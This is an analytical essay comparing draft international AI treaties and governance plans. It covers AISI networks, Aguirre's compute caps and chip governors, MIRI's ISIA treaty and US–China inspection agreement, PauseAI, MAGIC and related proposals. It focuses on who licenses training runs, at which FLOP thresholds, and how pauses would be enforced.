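- If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the states must make sure that development pauses. The institutes should be convinced that a model is safe enough, so doubt counts against the developer.

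Public bodies, usually the institutes, would test the model at intervals during training, with access to at least some of its internal workings. Accredited private firms could audit security and governance, which requires less sensitive information. Governance auditors would assess how the company manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use, and an international institution might inspect sites so that states need not rely on each other's word.

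The treaty would ideally cover military models. It makes no exception for an international laboratory, so GUARD, the joint laboratory in *A Narrow Path*, would have to submit its training runs to the institutes.

It is much less clear who in the network decides. In their summary, Scholefield and colleagues give the network authority to pause development, but their list of provisions refers only to the institutes, in the plural, and leaves enforcement to the states. They propose no voting rule, lead institute or way to settle disagreements.

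Access to the models would probably settle much of this in practice. Scholefield and colleagues accept that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so the others would have to recognise its results. Suppose that the American institute approves an American model, and the British and Chinese institutes read the report and think the model is too dangerous. The treaty could handle this in three ways:

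- The home institute's view prevails. This is national licensing, with foreign colleagues as critics.
- Any institute can block the model. The wording that "AISIs should be convinced" fits this reading best, but it would give every member a veto, including a rival power.
- The majority decides. This would amount to international licensing by people who mostly have not examined the model.

Since only the home government can enforce a pause, the home institute's view would probably prevail unless the drafters added a rule. The states would still gain something, because the dissenting institutes could publish their objections or their governments could raise them with Washington, but the American developer would be free to continue.

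The existing network would need a new mandate to take on this job. When its members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), they described themselves as "technical organisations". They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it has ten members, including the United States but not China. The British institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first joint guidance, which advises independent evaluators on how to run tests. China has no single official institute, although researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that do similar work, so Beijing would first have to decide which of them could represent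 it.

Waiting for the danger to appear also creates a strategic problem, because states could race to the edge and only then find out whether they were able to stop. The audits would partly address this, since they would begin well before any pause and give inspectors some practice. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* raised a more difficult version of the problem, which is that dominant states rarely give up an advantage, as the large polluters have shown in carbon negotiations. The condition makes the treaty easier to sign but harder to obey. A pause would most hurt the country whose company was ahead, and that country's own institute would have the best view of the evidence.

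### Aguirre's staged licensing

Aguirre's plan gives more of the early work to one country. It builds on his 2023 essay, *Close the Gates*, which called for hard national and international limits on AI. The 2025 version, *Keep the Future Human*, sets those limits at 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one.

The training limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the IAIO sketch, and no AI system had reached it when Aguirre wrote. The limit on running a model restricts how much computation per second can go into a system's outputs, so that nobody can make a permitted model far more powerful by running it on an enormous cluster. A speed of 10^20 FLOP/s is roughly that of 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed, which would need just under four months to perform 10^27 operations.

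The *Appendixes* to the essay give an example of how governments could introduce the limits in four steps:

1. **Pause.** The US executive branch asks companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. Washington urges other countries to do the same and indicates that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
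2. **American oversight and licensing.** Within about a year, companies operating in the United States must register every run above 10^25 FLOP with a federal agency. Chip makers must build in controls, so that a cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100 chips) needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to go on computing. The custodian of the hardware reports its total use to the agency.
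3. **International oversight.** The United States, China and any other countries that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency similar to the IAEA. Members adopt hardware rules at least as strict as the American ones, and custodians report to the international agency as well as their own.
4. **International verification and enforcement.** The hardware reports directly to the international agency, which agrees limits with the member states. These limits then become law in each member state. The agency can lower them if algorithms improve, or raise them if scientists can offer strong enough guarantees of safety.

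The companies that sell the chips would be the governors by default, although Aguirre notes that other arrangements are possible. A governor can permit computation in small amounts and end a run by withholding the next permission, so in the early stages a company such as Nvidia might have more immediate control over a training run than any regulator.

The state issues the licence. In another appendix, Aguirre sorts AI systems by three properties: autonomy (carrying out long tasks with little supervision), generality (a wide range of uses) and intelligence (matching human experts at what the system does best).

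| System | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use; possibly a safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | That authority approves a safety and security plan | A safety case with much stronger guarantees, including a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
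| Above either compute limit | Banned unless an international agreement raises the limit | Banned on the same terms |

GPT-4 counts as strong only in generality, and AlphaFold only in intelligence. Many of today's AI agents would probably be strong in all three properties and so need approval before training. If a system is strong in two, national authorities in every country where people can use it would have to approve its safety case and audits. A foreign regulator could therefore keep such a model out of its own market but could not stop the developer from training it.

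The plan counts a large model's training compute toward the total of any small model that learns from its output. For example, a developer might use 10^24 FLOP to train a model on text written by a model that took 5 × 10^26. The new model would count as 5.01 × 10^26, more than 500 times what the developer used to train it directly. This rule closes an obvious loophole, but it requires regulators to trace where training data came from, which they can't learn from the chips alone.

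Aguirre expects the compute limits to restrict capability less over time. He cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same applied to the most capable models, after five years 10^27 FLOP would produce about as much capability as 10^29 FLOP does today. The international agency could respond by lowering the limits, which gives it power over developers even though it grants no licences. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path* but thinks its single joint laboratory would take more political will and coordination.

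### Can a body that only certifies or audits stop a training run?

The main objection to all these designs is that the international body cannot stop a particular training run. A regulator, perhaps a captured one, might approve a dangerous model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train. On 100,000 H100 chips at full speed, training would take about 12 days, and even a much less efficient run might finish within a couple of months. The IAIO might learn of the mistake at its next assessment. It could then withdraw the country's certificate, which would hurt that country's AI exporters, but the model would already exist.

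Trager and colleagues reply that a central inspectorate might well be slower. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where politics can delay a response for a long time. A national regulator can act at once under its own laws. In 2015, for instance, after a Russian charter flight from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in the Sinai, Britain stopped all flights to and from the airport without waiting for an international ruling.

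This is a good argument against copying the IAEA, but it answers only part of the objection. An agency that could refuse a licence before training would not need to refer anything to the Security Council. The British decision also protected British passengers, because they no longer flew on that route, but refusing to import an AI product does not protect a country from a pathogen that someone designs with the model abroad.

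*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a related scheme in which national regulators would eventually approve frontier training runs in advance and an international agency would certify the regulators. States without certification could not import advanced chips. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each nuclear item under export control, compared with one to three for many steps in the AI supply chain. Losing access to new chips would be a serious threat to any state that wants to stay at the frontier, but it would mainly limit the next run, because the state would already have the chips for its current one.

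Belfield also describes a way to find secret runs without learning what they contain. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. This would help find a run that a company was hiding from its government, but not help an auditor who thought a government had been wrong to approve a run, because the auditor would know only that the chip was busy.

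Secrecy is the main reason to accept this weakness, because certifying a regulator reveals much less about a laboratory's methods than judging one of the laboratory's training runs. Scholefield and colleagues propose closer examination of the models, but they rely on each institute to test its own country's developers and on each state to enforce the result.

Aguirre's compute limits largely avoid this trade-off, because an agency needs only accurate reports from the chips to check whether a run exceeded 10^27 FLOP, and doesn't have to see the model or the data. Aguirre also mentions that chips could require signed permission from several governors before they continue. If one of those signatures had to come from the international agency, it could stop an oversized run even if the home government objected. Aguirre's four steps do not give the agency that signature. Adding it would turn national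 licensing into dual approval by a state and a treaty body, and the United States and China would each have to accept that outsiders could switch off their largest data centres.

Below the limit, the objection still applies, because in all three designs the developer's own state judges whether a particular model is safe. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm one bad decision could do. Aviation regulators can learn from a crash and correct the rule, so an audit that finds a weak regulator a year late is still useful. If a single training run could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a late audit would be useless, and the only effective outside check would be one that could block the run before it began.

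## Which drafts require approval from outside the developer's own state?

A few drafts give outsiders the power to block a training run before it begins. Two come from MIRI, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. Under MIRI's annotated treaty, published on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, a new global body called the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would decide. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, inspectors from the United States and China would decide. The campaign group PauseAI also wants an international agency to approve training runs, but it has written a policy plan rather than a treaty.

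Both MIRI drafts ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require outside approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any existing model, because developers could otherwise keep improving the many large models already released. The approval threshold is quite low, since sixteen H100 chips could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

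### The agency and its council

MIRI modeled ISIA's structure on that of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Every member state has one vote in a Conference of the Parties, which meets at least once a year. The conference sets policy and the budget, and elects ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. A Technical Secretariat does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the council appoints for four years.

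The five permanent members have no veto on this council. Its members try to reach consensus for 24 hours and then vote, and most proposals pass with a majority of those present. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can be enough. Appointing the Director-General or exempting a run from the ban requires a two-thirds majority. If that means two thirds of the whole council, the ten elected members could exempt a run even if all five permanent members objected.

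The United States and China seem unlikely to accept this. The drafters acknowledge in their notes that governments might refuse to give an international organisation so much authority, or might suspect that its most powerful members would control it.

Under Article IV, the developer's government, rather than the developer, reports a planned training run to ISIA. The government hands over all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency then begins a 30-day review. Article IV doesn't specify which part of ISIA decides, but it is presumably the secretariat, since a government can appeal to the Director-General or the council if the review takes too long.

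The drafters' notes describe the arrangement in Article IV as "reporting but not approval", which does not fit the article's text. ISIA can deny a run, its silence counts as approval, and the council can give certain kinds of work a presumption of approval. These provisions would make no sense if developers did not need approval. But the article allows denial only when ISIA's staff could not see enough of the data. Perhaps the drafters meant that runs should go ahead unless the developer hides something.

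In practice the agency could still stop almost any run in the band, because it can extend its review as often as it likes and its pause orders can cover a whole class of runs. So this is international licensing, despite the notes, although the agency would find it easier to delay or interrupt a run than to refuse one outright.

### Two inspectors at the data centre

MIRI's next draft moved away from a strong central agency. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (August 2025) presented a version with an international monitoring body like the IAEA, and remarked that the American–Soviet nuclear treaties had worked without one. The November agreement is close to an alternative mentioned in the notes to the ISIA treaty, which starts with the United States and China checking each other.

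The agreement has no conference of all the parties. Its Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree on every decision to do something new. The council can invite other states to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but they do not vote. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) replaces the secretariat. It coordinates the monitoring, while the states do much of the inspecting themselves. Each council member can veto the CTB's decisions.

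Suppose that a company in Paris plans a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The procedure under Article IV is as follows:

1. The French government reports the run to the CTB, with all the code, all the data and an estimate of the FLOP. CTB staff examine the material at the data centre or through a secure system. They can ask for more documents, and can deny the run if they do not get enough access to the data. They also agree in advance which small changes the company may make during training.
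2. American and Chinese inspectors come to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, a list of permitted techniques that the CTB maintains.
3. Both inspectors must approve the run in writing before it starts. Either of them can refuse or demand changes. Article IV sets no deadline and does not oblige them to give reasons.
4. During training, the CTB can monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. It can also ask for the finished model, and it can order a pause.

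The French government takes no decision at any of these steps, and France has no seat on the council. The French company therefore needs the consent of two foreign powers, while an American company would get one of the two signatures from its own government. Scher and colleagues expect the council to admit other powerful states over time. But Article IV names only American and Chinese inspectors, so a new member would get a veto over the CTB but would not be one of the signatories at the data centre.

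Under both MIRI drafts, if a developer exceeds the Article IV limits without both signatures, the project is presumed to aim at superintelligence. The other parties could then respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, force.

The whitelist is new in the November agreement. It is meant to stop developers from using better algorithms to make much more capable models while staying under the FLOP limit. Inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research. A company with a secret technique would have to disclose it to the CTB or not use it in any run above 10^22 FLOP. Either power could also keep a useful technique off the list, because changes to it are subject to the council's veto.

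The decision rules of the two drafts differ in most other respects too:

| Decision | ISIA treaty | November agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting a run in the band | The agency reviews it; silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors both sign; the CTB can also deny the run |
| Pausing a run | The agency orders it | The CTB orders it, but either council member can veto CTB decisions |
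| Exempting safe work, such as medical technology or self-driving cars | Two thirds of the council | The CTB, unless a council member vetoes it |
| Sending inspectors to a suspected secret site | Majority of the council | Both council members |
| Sharing details of a declared run | Only if the agency finds a violation | The CTB informs the United States and China |

### Pausing a run that has started

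Each council member can veto CTB decisions, including orders to pause a training run. If the CTB ordered a pause because a Chinese laboratory's half-trained model showed alarming abilities, China could apparently cancel the order. The American inspector could not stop the run either, because the inspectors' approval is required to start a run and Article IV has no procedure for withdrawing it.

The drafters may not have intended to let a state veto a pause, since MIRI's summary of the agreement describes the pause power without mentioning a veto. Under the ISIA treaty, a government would presumably have to persuade a majority of the council to overturn a pause, which would be much harder than vetoing it.

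The flaw may matter little in practice. A data centre running 100,000 H100 chips at full speed could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours, leaving monitors little time to notice a problem and order a pause. They would have more time at smaller sites, but at large ones nearly all of the protection would have to come from the check before training, which is strict under the November agreement. A government that vetoed a pause would also have to expect its rival to refuse the next signature.

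The short running times create a problem for ordinary users, though. A hospital group that wanted to train a diagnostic model in an afternoon would first need two inspectors on site and a review of all its code and data. The CTB can give such work a presumption of approval, but Article IV describes this as the CTB's approval, and it is unclear whether the hospital would still need the two signatures. If it would, the presumption would save very little time for runs below the ban.

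### What happens if the two powers disagree?

If the American and Chinese inspectors disagree about a run, the run does not happen. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would accept this because dangerous capabilities are so hard to predict that they would rather set the limits too low than too high. Any single refusal would also matter fairly little, since the largest run an inspector could refuse would use about a quarter of the training compute of DeepSeek-R1.

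An inspector could still refuse to approve a rival's run to help a company at home. The inspectors' stated task is to check the code against the whitelist, but the sentence that lets them withhold approval attaches no conditions to it. The United States and China can each retaliate against the other, which should discourage such refusals, but France can't retaliate in the same way.

Disagreements over other decisions are more worrying, because they lead by default to less oversight instead of less training. As worded, Article III requires the council to approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, by consensus. The state under suspicion would then have a say in whether the inspectors came. The two powers would also have to agree on each new Director-General. If the CTB tightened a threshold in an emergency, the change would lapse after 30 days unless both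 council members supported it. The council can also arbitrate disputes between the parties, which is awkward when its only two members are the ones in dispute.

Ending the halt would also require both powers to agree. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. If only one government were convinced, the other could keep the ban in place, and the convinced government could then only withdraw, with 12 months' notice.

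Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that two governments can change a rule faster than a hundred can, and that no agreement would work without both leading AI powers. This is a reasonable defence of a veto over the agreement as a whole, since either power could wreck it by leaving anyway. It does not explain why a Chinese inspector should be able to veto a particular training run in Paris.

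The better argument for the signatures is that a neutral official's report might not reassure governments that suspect each other of hiding chips. When MIRI announced the agreement, it did not expect the participants to "blindly trust each other", and Scher and colleagues made the same point at length in the text. An inspector from a rival power has a strong reason to look closely. Regulatory capture, the main weakness of *A Narrow Path*, is also much less of a worry when one of the signatures comes from a government that would suffer if the developer cheated.

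Arms control is a partial precedent for outside approval. Scher and colleagues point to START I, the 1991 American–Soviet treaty under which the two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. The inspectors counted and measured weapons to check that the other side was keeping to agreed limits, but neither side needed the other's approval to build a permitted missile. The treaty shows that rivals will accept inspections, but it is much weaker evidence that they would seek each other's permission.

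### What the inspectors would learn

Both drafts let outsiders see the complete training code. To limit leaks, staff would view data under supervision, and the system would log what they opened. The November agreement also bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices off site. Engineers could still remember code they had seen.

The November agreement also allows wider sharing of information. ISIA would keep the details of a declared run to itself unless it found a violation, while the CTB would pass information about every declared run to the United States and China so they could check it independently. The agreement does not limit what that information may include. The CTB can also request the finished model, and a company might reasonably worry about who else would get a copy.

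Governments would have the same worry, because Article IV covers training runs by states as well as by companies. If the Pentagon wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP on classified satellite images, it would need written approval from a Chinese official, who would have to read the code. The drafters' notes list classified data among the material that the access rules should protect. The CTB could exempt some military work if the Director-General considered it safe, but China could veto the exemption.

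Two features of the agreement make leaks less valuable than they would be under most licensing systems. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal, so a foreign inspector never reads the code for a new frontier model. And if the whitelist works, the code for a permitted run should contain no secret algorithms. An inspector could still learn important secrets from the data and the engineering, such as how a company keeps thousands of chips working together, but these would not let a rival leap ahead.

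Scher and colleagues openly accept the remaining risk that a few engineering techniques will be stolen, along with the loss of the American lead in AI, and argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse. They think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting both. A defence ministry that thinks the danger is a thousand times smaller would probably refuse to admit the inspectors.

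Better technology might ease the conflict. Scher and colleagues want to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would reduce the need for inspections, and cite an estimate that making them robust against a capable state would take two to five years. In June 2026 MIRI published a project on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that might let monitors check what a chip is doing without exposing all its contents.

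MIRI has not changed the approval procedure since November 2025. Its May 2026 summary still has both inspectors on site. The version by Scher and colleagues in the July 2026 conference proceedings keeps the same thresholds but says more vaguely that "coalition authorities" must approve runs in the band. It refers readers to the full 2025 text for the exact procedure.

### PauseAI's agency

Under PauseAI's (2024) plan, an international AI safety agency, rather than the member states, would approve every new training run above a certain size (for example, one billion parameters). The agency would also have to approve each model before release, after it had been tested for dangerous capabilities. The training articles in the MIRI drafts require no such approval for release.

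PauseAI sets a stricter condition for larger systems. Developers could train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^12 parameters, only if its safety "can be guaranteed". The same condition applies to smaller models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4. The plan does not specify which body would judge the guarantee, but a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would almost certainly have more than a billion parameters, so it would need the agency's approval in any case. PauseAI accepts that such a guarantee may never be possible, in which case the ban would be permanent.

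PauseAI compares its agency to the IAEA, but the agency would be considerably more powerful, because the IAEA does not license reactors. If PauseAI kept its example parameter threshold, the agency would have to read applications from students and small companies as well as from the leading laboratories. GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and many models of that size now run on phones.

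The plan gives much less detail than the MIRI drafts on how the agency would reach decisions. It describes no council or voting rule, and it doesn't explain what a government could do about a refusal. PauseAI has been clearer about vetoes. It wants every UN member to sign the treaty and considers the United States and China crucial, but it asked for a treaty process "impervious to vetoes by any single country" because ordinary negotiations are slow and one state can block them (PauseAI, 2025). This concerns how governments would adopt the treaty, not how the agency would judge a run. It still differs greatly from MIRI's agreement, in which two countries can each block almost everything.

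The version by PauseAI (2026) keeps the agency, now called the AI Safety Agency, but adds a veto for groups of states. A "sufficiently large coalition" of countries could block the release of a superhuman system even if the agency found it safe. The coalition could object to the instructions that the developers had given the system or to the values they had trained into it. This political test is reasonable, since a safe system could still serve its builders' interests at everyone else's expense. The veto would apply only to release, so the agency alone would still decide on training.

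### Two licences for the same run

Dual approval by a state and a treaty body has different strengths from dual approval by two rival states. With a state and a treaty body, the home regulator could consider domestic law and the developer's record, while the treaty body could catch a regulator that had become too friendly with the industry. A treaty body official would also have less to gain from blocking a training run than an inspector from a rival power would, but the rival might not believe the treaty body. Two rival states would each have an inspector they trust taking part in the review, but would also have to accept one from a competitor.

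PauseAI's proposal and the ISIA treaty require international approval but not a national licence. No published draft seems to require both for the same training run. Under the plans of ControlAI, Trager and colleagues, and Belfield, developers need permission only from their own government, and international bodies check the governments. Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, each state regulates AI systems above one threshold and prohibits them above another. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, includes licensing for higher-risk AI "based on common safety standards". It does not add a second licence, but it has an international agency set standards and monitor how states apply them.

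MIRI's November agreement comes closest to combining national and international approval, though only for American and Chinese developers. An American company would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and the CTB could separately deny the run for lack of access to the data. However, under Article IV the American inspector would check the code against the coalition's whitelist, which is a narrower job than a regulator has under a domestic licensing law. A developer in any third country would also need American and Chinese approval and could be denied by the CTB, but it would not need approval from its own government.

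The MIRI drafts limit what states may allow but leave them free to be stricter, so a government could add its own licence. The training licences proposed by Trager and colleagues and by ControlAI would hardly ever apply alongside them, however, because they start at or above the level where MIRI's ban begins.

PauseAI's plan overlaps with the national licensing plans. If Britain adopted the licences in ControlAI's brief and also joined PauseAI's treaty, a British company planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would need permission from both the British regulator and the treaty's international agency. Neither group has written rules for that combination. They would have to settle who reviews the application first, and whether the agency may rely on the British regulator's tests or must examine the code for itself.

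Plan A, the most prominent new proposal of 2026, is among the drafts that require a rival state's approval. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published it in July. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier development jointly, so that neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of AI chips through audited sites, using verification technology that would take one to two years to develop.

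Unlike MIRI's agreement, Plan A would have the two powers jointly supervise training far above 10^24 FLOP. It allows rapid scaling in the early 2030s and a pause in the mid-2030s, when models reach the level of a human genius, so that researchers can work on alignment. It lacks MIRI's ceiling and whitelist, which keep the most valuable secrets from inspectors, and relies instead on mutual transparency. Each government would have to accept that its rival could learn a great deal about its best models.

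## Which drafts reserve the largest training runs for one joint laboratory?

Some drafts would take the largest training runs away from companies and individual governments, and allow them only in a laboratory that many states run jointly. *A Narrow Path* proposes one called GUARD, which grew out of an earlier design for such a laboratory, the MAGIC consortium. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) also includes one, as does the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. These designs differ on how much national regulators would still license, and on whether some training runs are too dangerous even for the joint laboratory. Plan A, by contrast, would have rival governments supervise the largest runs together.

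### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that MAGIC be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Some proposals of the time relied on testing a model after its developer had finished it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is too late because a model can gain abilities quickly during training, and they point out that governments don't wait for someone to engineer a biological weapon before controlling it. They argue that somebody has to watch each large run as it happens and be able to abort it, and conclude that this requires a single facility and a moratorium everywhere else.

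The last step in the argument for a single laboratory is the weakest, because the MIRI drafts would let outsiders check the code before a run and ask for checkpoints during it while many developers carried on working. A monopoly would add freedom from competition. MAGIC's researchers could stop for a year to investigate a worrying result, which a company in a race probably could not do.

Member states would enforce the moratorium through cloud companies. Each government would order the providers on its territory to block any training run above a limit, and the members would check one another's enforcement. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues expect governments to need no new monitoring at home, because providers already track the size of their customers' runs. But cloud providers can't block a company that trains in its own data centre, so governments would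 also need something like the data-centre licences that Trager and colleagues and ControlAI propose.

The paper leaves national authorities very little to license. It discusses their role in a footnote, which suggests two thresholds. Runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold", for which the footnote gives no number, would face monitoring, reporting and regular audits by the country where they take place. Runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. National authorities would therefore have to monitor runs between the two thresholds but would have no stated power to refuse them. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue as before.

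Researchers at MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them easier to interpret and bound. They would move on to more capable models only after proving these safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. MAGIC's first products would be narrow, such as medical discoveries, and it would check them for risks before sharing them with every member. The site would have no internet connection, and staff would work in separate compartments and face prison for leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore.

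The proposal for MAGIC, a joint AI laboratory, compares it to CERN, the European particle physics centre, and to ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France. Both are unique because they cost too much for one country to copy, though no law forbids it. MAGIC would need a law against copying it, since several companies can already afford to do the same work.

Political feasibility and legislation are deliberately outside the paper's scope. It also has no provisions for a council, a voting rule or a procedure for approving MAGIC's own training runs, so it is closer to a description of a laboratory than to a draft treaty.

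### Licences below the cap

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) gave national regulators a more definite role. Akash Wasil co-wrote the first version, published shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but the September 2025 revision lists only Miotti as author.

The plan would let only MAGIC train models above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Between that and a lower "danger threshold", a developer would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. The regulator would normally be a national one certified by MAGIC, although some passages also let MAGIC or another international regulator fill this role. Below the danger threshold, developers would not have to deal with MAGIC at all.

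The middle band resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, but here the certifier, MAGIC, would also run the world's only advanced laboratory, set both thresholds and maintain a "kill switch" for emergencies. Whenever it lowered the moratorium threshold, work would move from private companies to its own staff. It would have good reason to lower the threshold as algorithms improved, but it could also do so just to get rid of its last competitors, and governments might have trouble telling which reason applied.

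The text also swaps the effects of setting the threshold too low and too high. It warns that a threshold set too low would let someone build AGI outside MAGIC and that one set too high would delay safe work, but a high threshold would leave more room for outsiders and a low one would hold back harmless projects.

A national licence might be impossible to earn. Miotti suggests evidence a developer could offer, such as knowing all the facts the model has learned, or showing that defeating its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But the paper concedes that AI experts do not know how to show safety in this way. A strict regulator would therefore have to reject nearly every general-purpose model in the band, as it would under the ban on "unbounded" AI in *A Narrow Path*.

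The kill switch is more practical. Governments would rehearse using it every few months, for example by contacting OpenAI and having it take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

Under the optimistic timetable, one major country would adopt a national cap, a second summit would consider a treaty within six months, and most major AI powers would sign it within 12 months of the first summit. The second summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, but it produced voluntary promises from companies rather than a treaty.

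### The compute-cap treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) puts the cap into treaty articles but does not exempt a joint laboratory. Each member state would have to prohibit civilian and military AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, it would regulate developers, who would have to show that they were following safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. A state could do this through licensing, though the article does not require it. Human-level AI and superintelligence would be illegal regardless of the compute used.

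The lower threshold would affect many people. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, could perform 10^21 operations in about 18 hours.

The ban on large systems covers their "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use". Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted compute, and anyone can download the model. A member state would therefore have to stop people from keeping copies, which hardly any government could do. The later MIRI drafts avoid this problem by restricting further training of existing models while letting people own them.

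Under Article VI, the members would negotiate in good faith to create an international agency. The agency would enforce the treaty, adjust the thresholds and conduct research on "highly powerful" AI systems. It could lift the moratorium if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

It is unclear whether the agency could itself train above the cap to get that evidence. On a strict reading it could not, because its host country would have to prohibit the agency's large models along with everyone else's, leaving it to learn what it could from systems below 10^24 FLOP. On a looser reading, the duty to research highly powerful systems implies permission to build them. *Taking control* plainly intends the looser reading, but the paper would not bind a country that ratified the treaty.

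Miotti and Wasil revised the treaty paper in September 2025 but seem to have changed little of substance. The revised text includes the danger threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the yearly meeting in Geneva to review the limits, both of which Scholefield and colleagues had described in March 2025. The cap is 10^24 FLOP, the figure Miotti and Wasil had recommended in 2023, although many models had passed it by 2025. The revision still doesn't mention the exempt consortium, an omission a reader noticed when the treaty first appeared.

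### Limits on the laboratory itself

According to Scholefield and colleagues, Bilge's TAISC would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. The laboratory would also research safety and alignment. Miotti and Wasil borrowed some of TAISC's principles in 2023.

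According to Scholefield and colleagues, TAISC's regulation also starts at 10^23 FLOP. If so, the treaty leaves no runs for states to license under its terms, because every run is either too small for the treaty to cover or reserved for the laboratory. A government could still license smaller runs under its own law.

The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* proposes similar measures: global compute thresholds, a compliance commission and a "CERN for AI Safety". The laboratory would pool resources and expertise, but the letter's list of core components does not reserve large training runs for it, so private developers who stayed under the thresholds could operate alongside it.

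The *Framework Convention* sorts AI by risk instead of FLOP. AI of negligible risk would need no common rules. Anyone developing or using AI of "manageable" risk would need a licence, usually from a national body that an international agency had accredited. In countries without such a body, the agency could issue licences itself. Only the joint laboratory could develop and run AI of "tolerable" risk. Nobody could develop AI of "unacceptable" risk until researchers had found adequate ways to control it.

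Cass-Beggs and colleagues also explain who would approve the laboratory's work, which Miotti did not do for GUARD. A council would authorise the laboratory's systems on the agency's recommendation, and only if their potential benefits to the world justified them. A separate scientific commission would estimate the risks. The people who wanted to train a model would therefore need approval from outside the laboratory, which MAGIC does not require.

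Sorting training runs into risk tiers would be difficult because someone has to do it before the model exists. A national regulator reviewing a plan from the country's leading AI company could call the risk manageable, which would let the company keep the project, or tolerable, which would allow the project only in the joint laboratory. A captured regulator would call it manageable.

The commission could reduce this discretion by rating whole types of system in advance, using compute as one sign of risk. Where scientists disagreed, officials would use the most cautious estimate in a reasonable range. In practice, this would probably bring back a FLOP threshold, though the council could move it as the evidence changed.

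States' share of licensing would change with the technology. If AI advanced slowly and researchers learned to control it, national regulators would handle almost everything and the laboratory would have few exclusive projects. If capabilities advanced faster than researchers' ability to control them, many of the most advanced systems would move to the laboratory, and even the laboratory would hold back from training the most powerful models it could.

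| Draft | Role of national authorities | Reserved for the joint laboratory | Banned for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Monitor and audit runs above a lower threshold | Above 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Miotti | Approve runs in a middle band, under MAGIC's certification | Above 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Miotti and Wasil | Regulate runs from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | No laboratory named | Above 10^24 FLOP, unless the agency lifts the ban |
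| TAISC, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it | Apparently none under the treaty | From 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| *Framework Convention* | License AI of manageable risk | AI of tolerable risk | AI of unacceptable risk, until controls exist |

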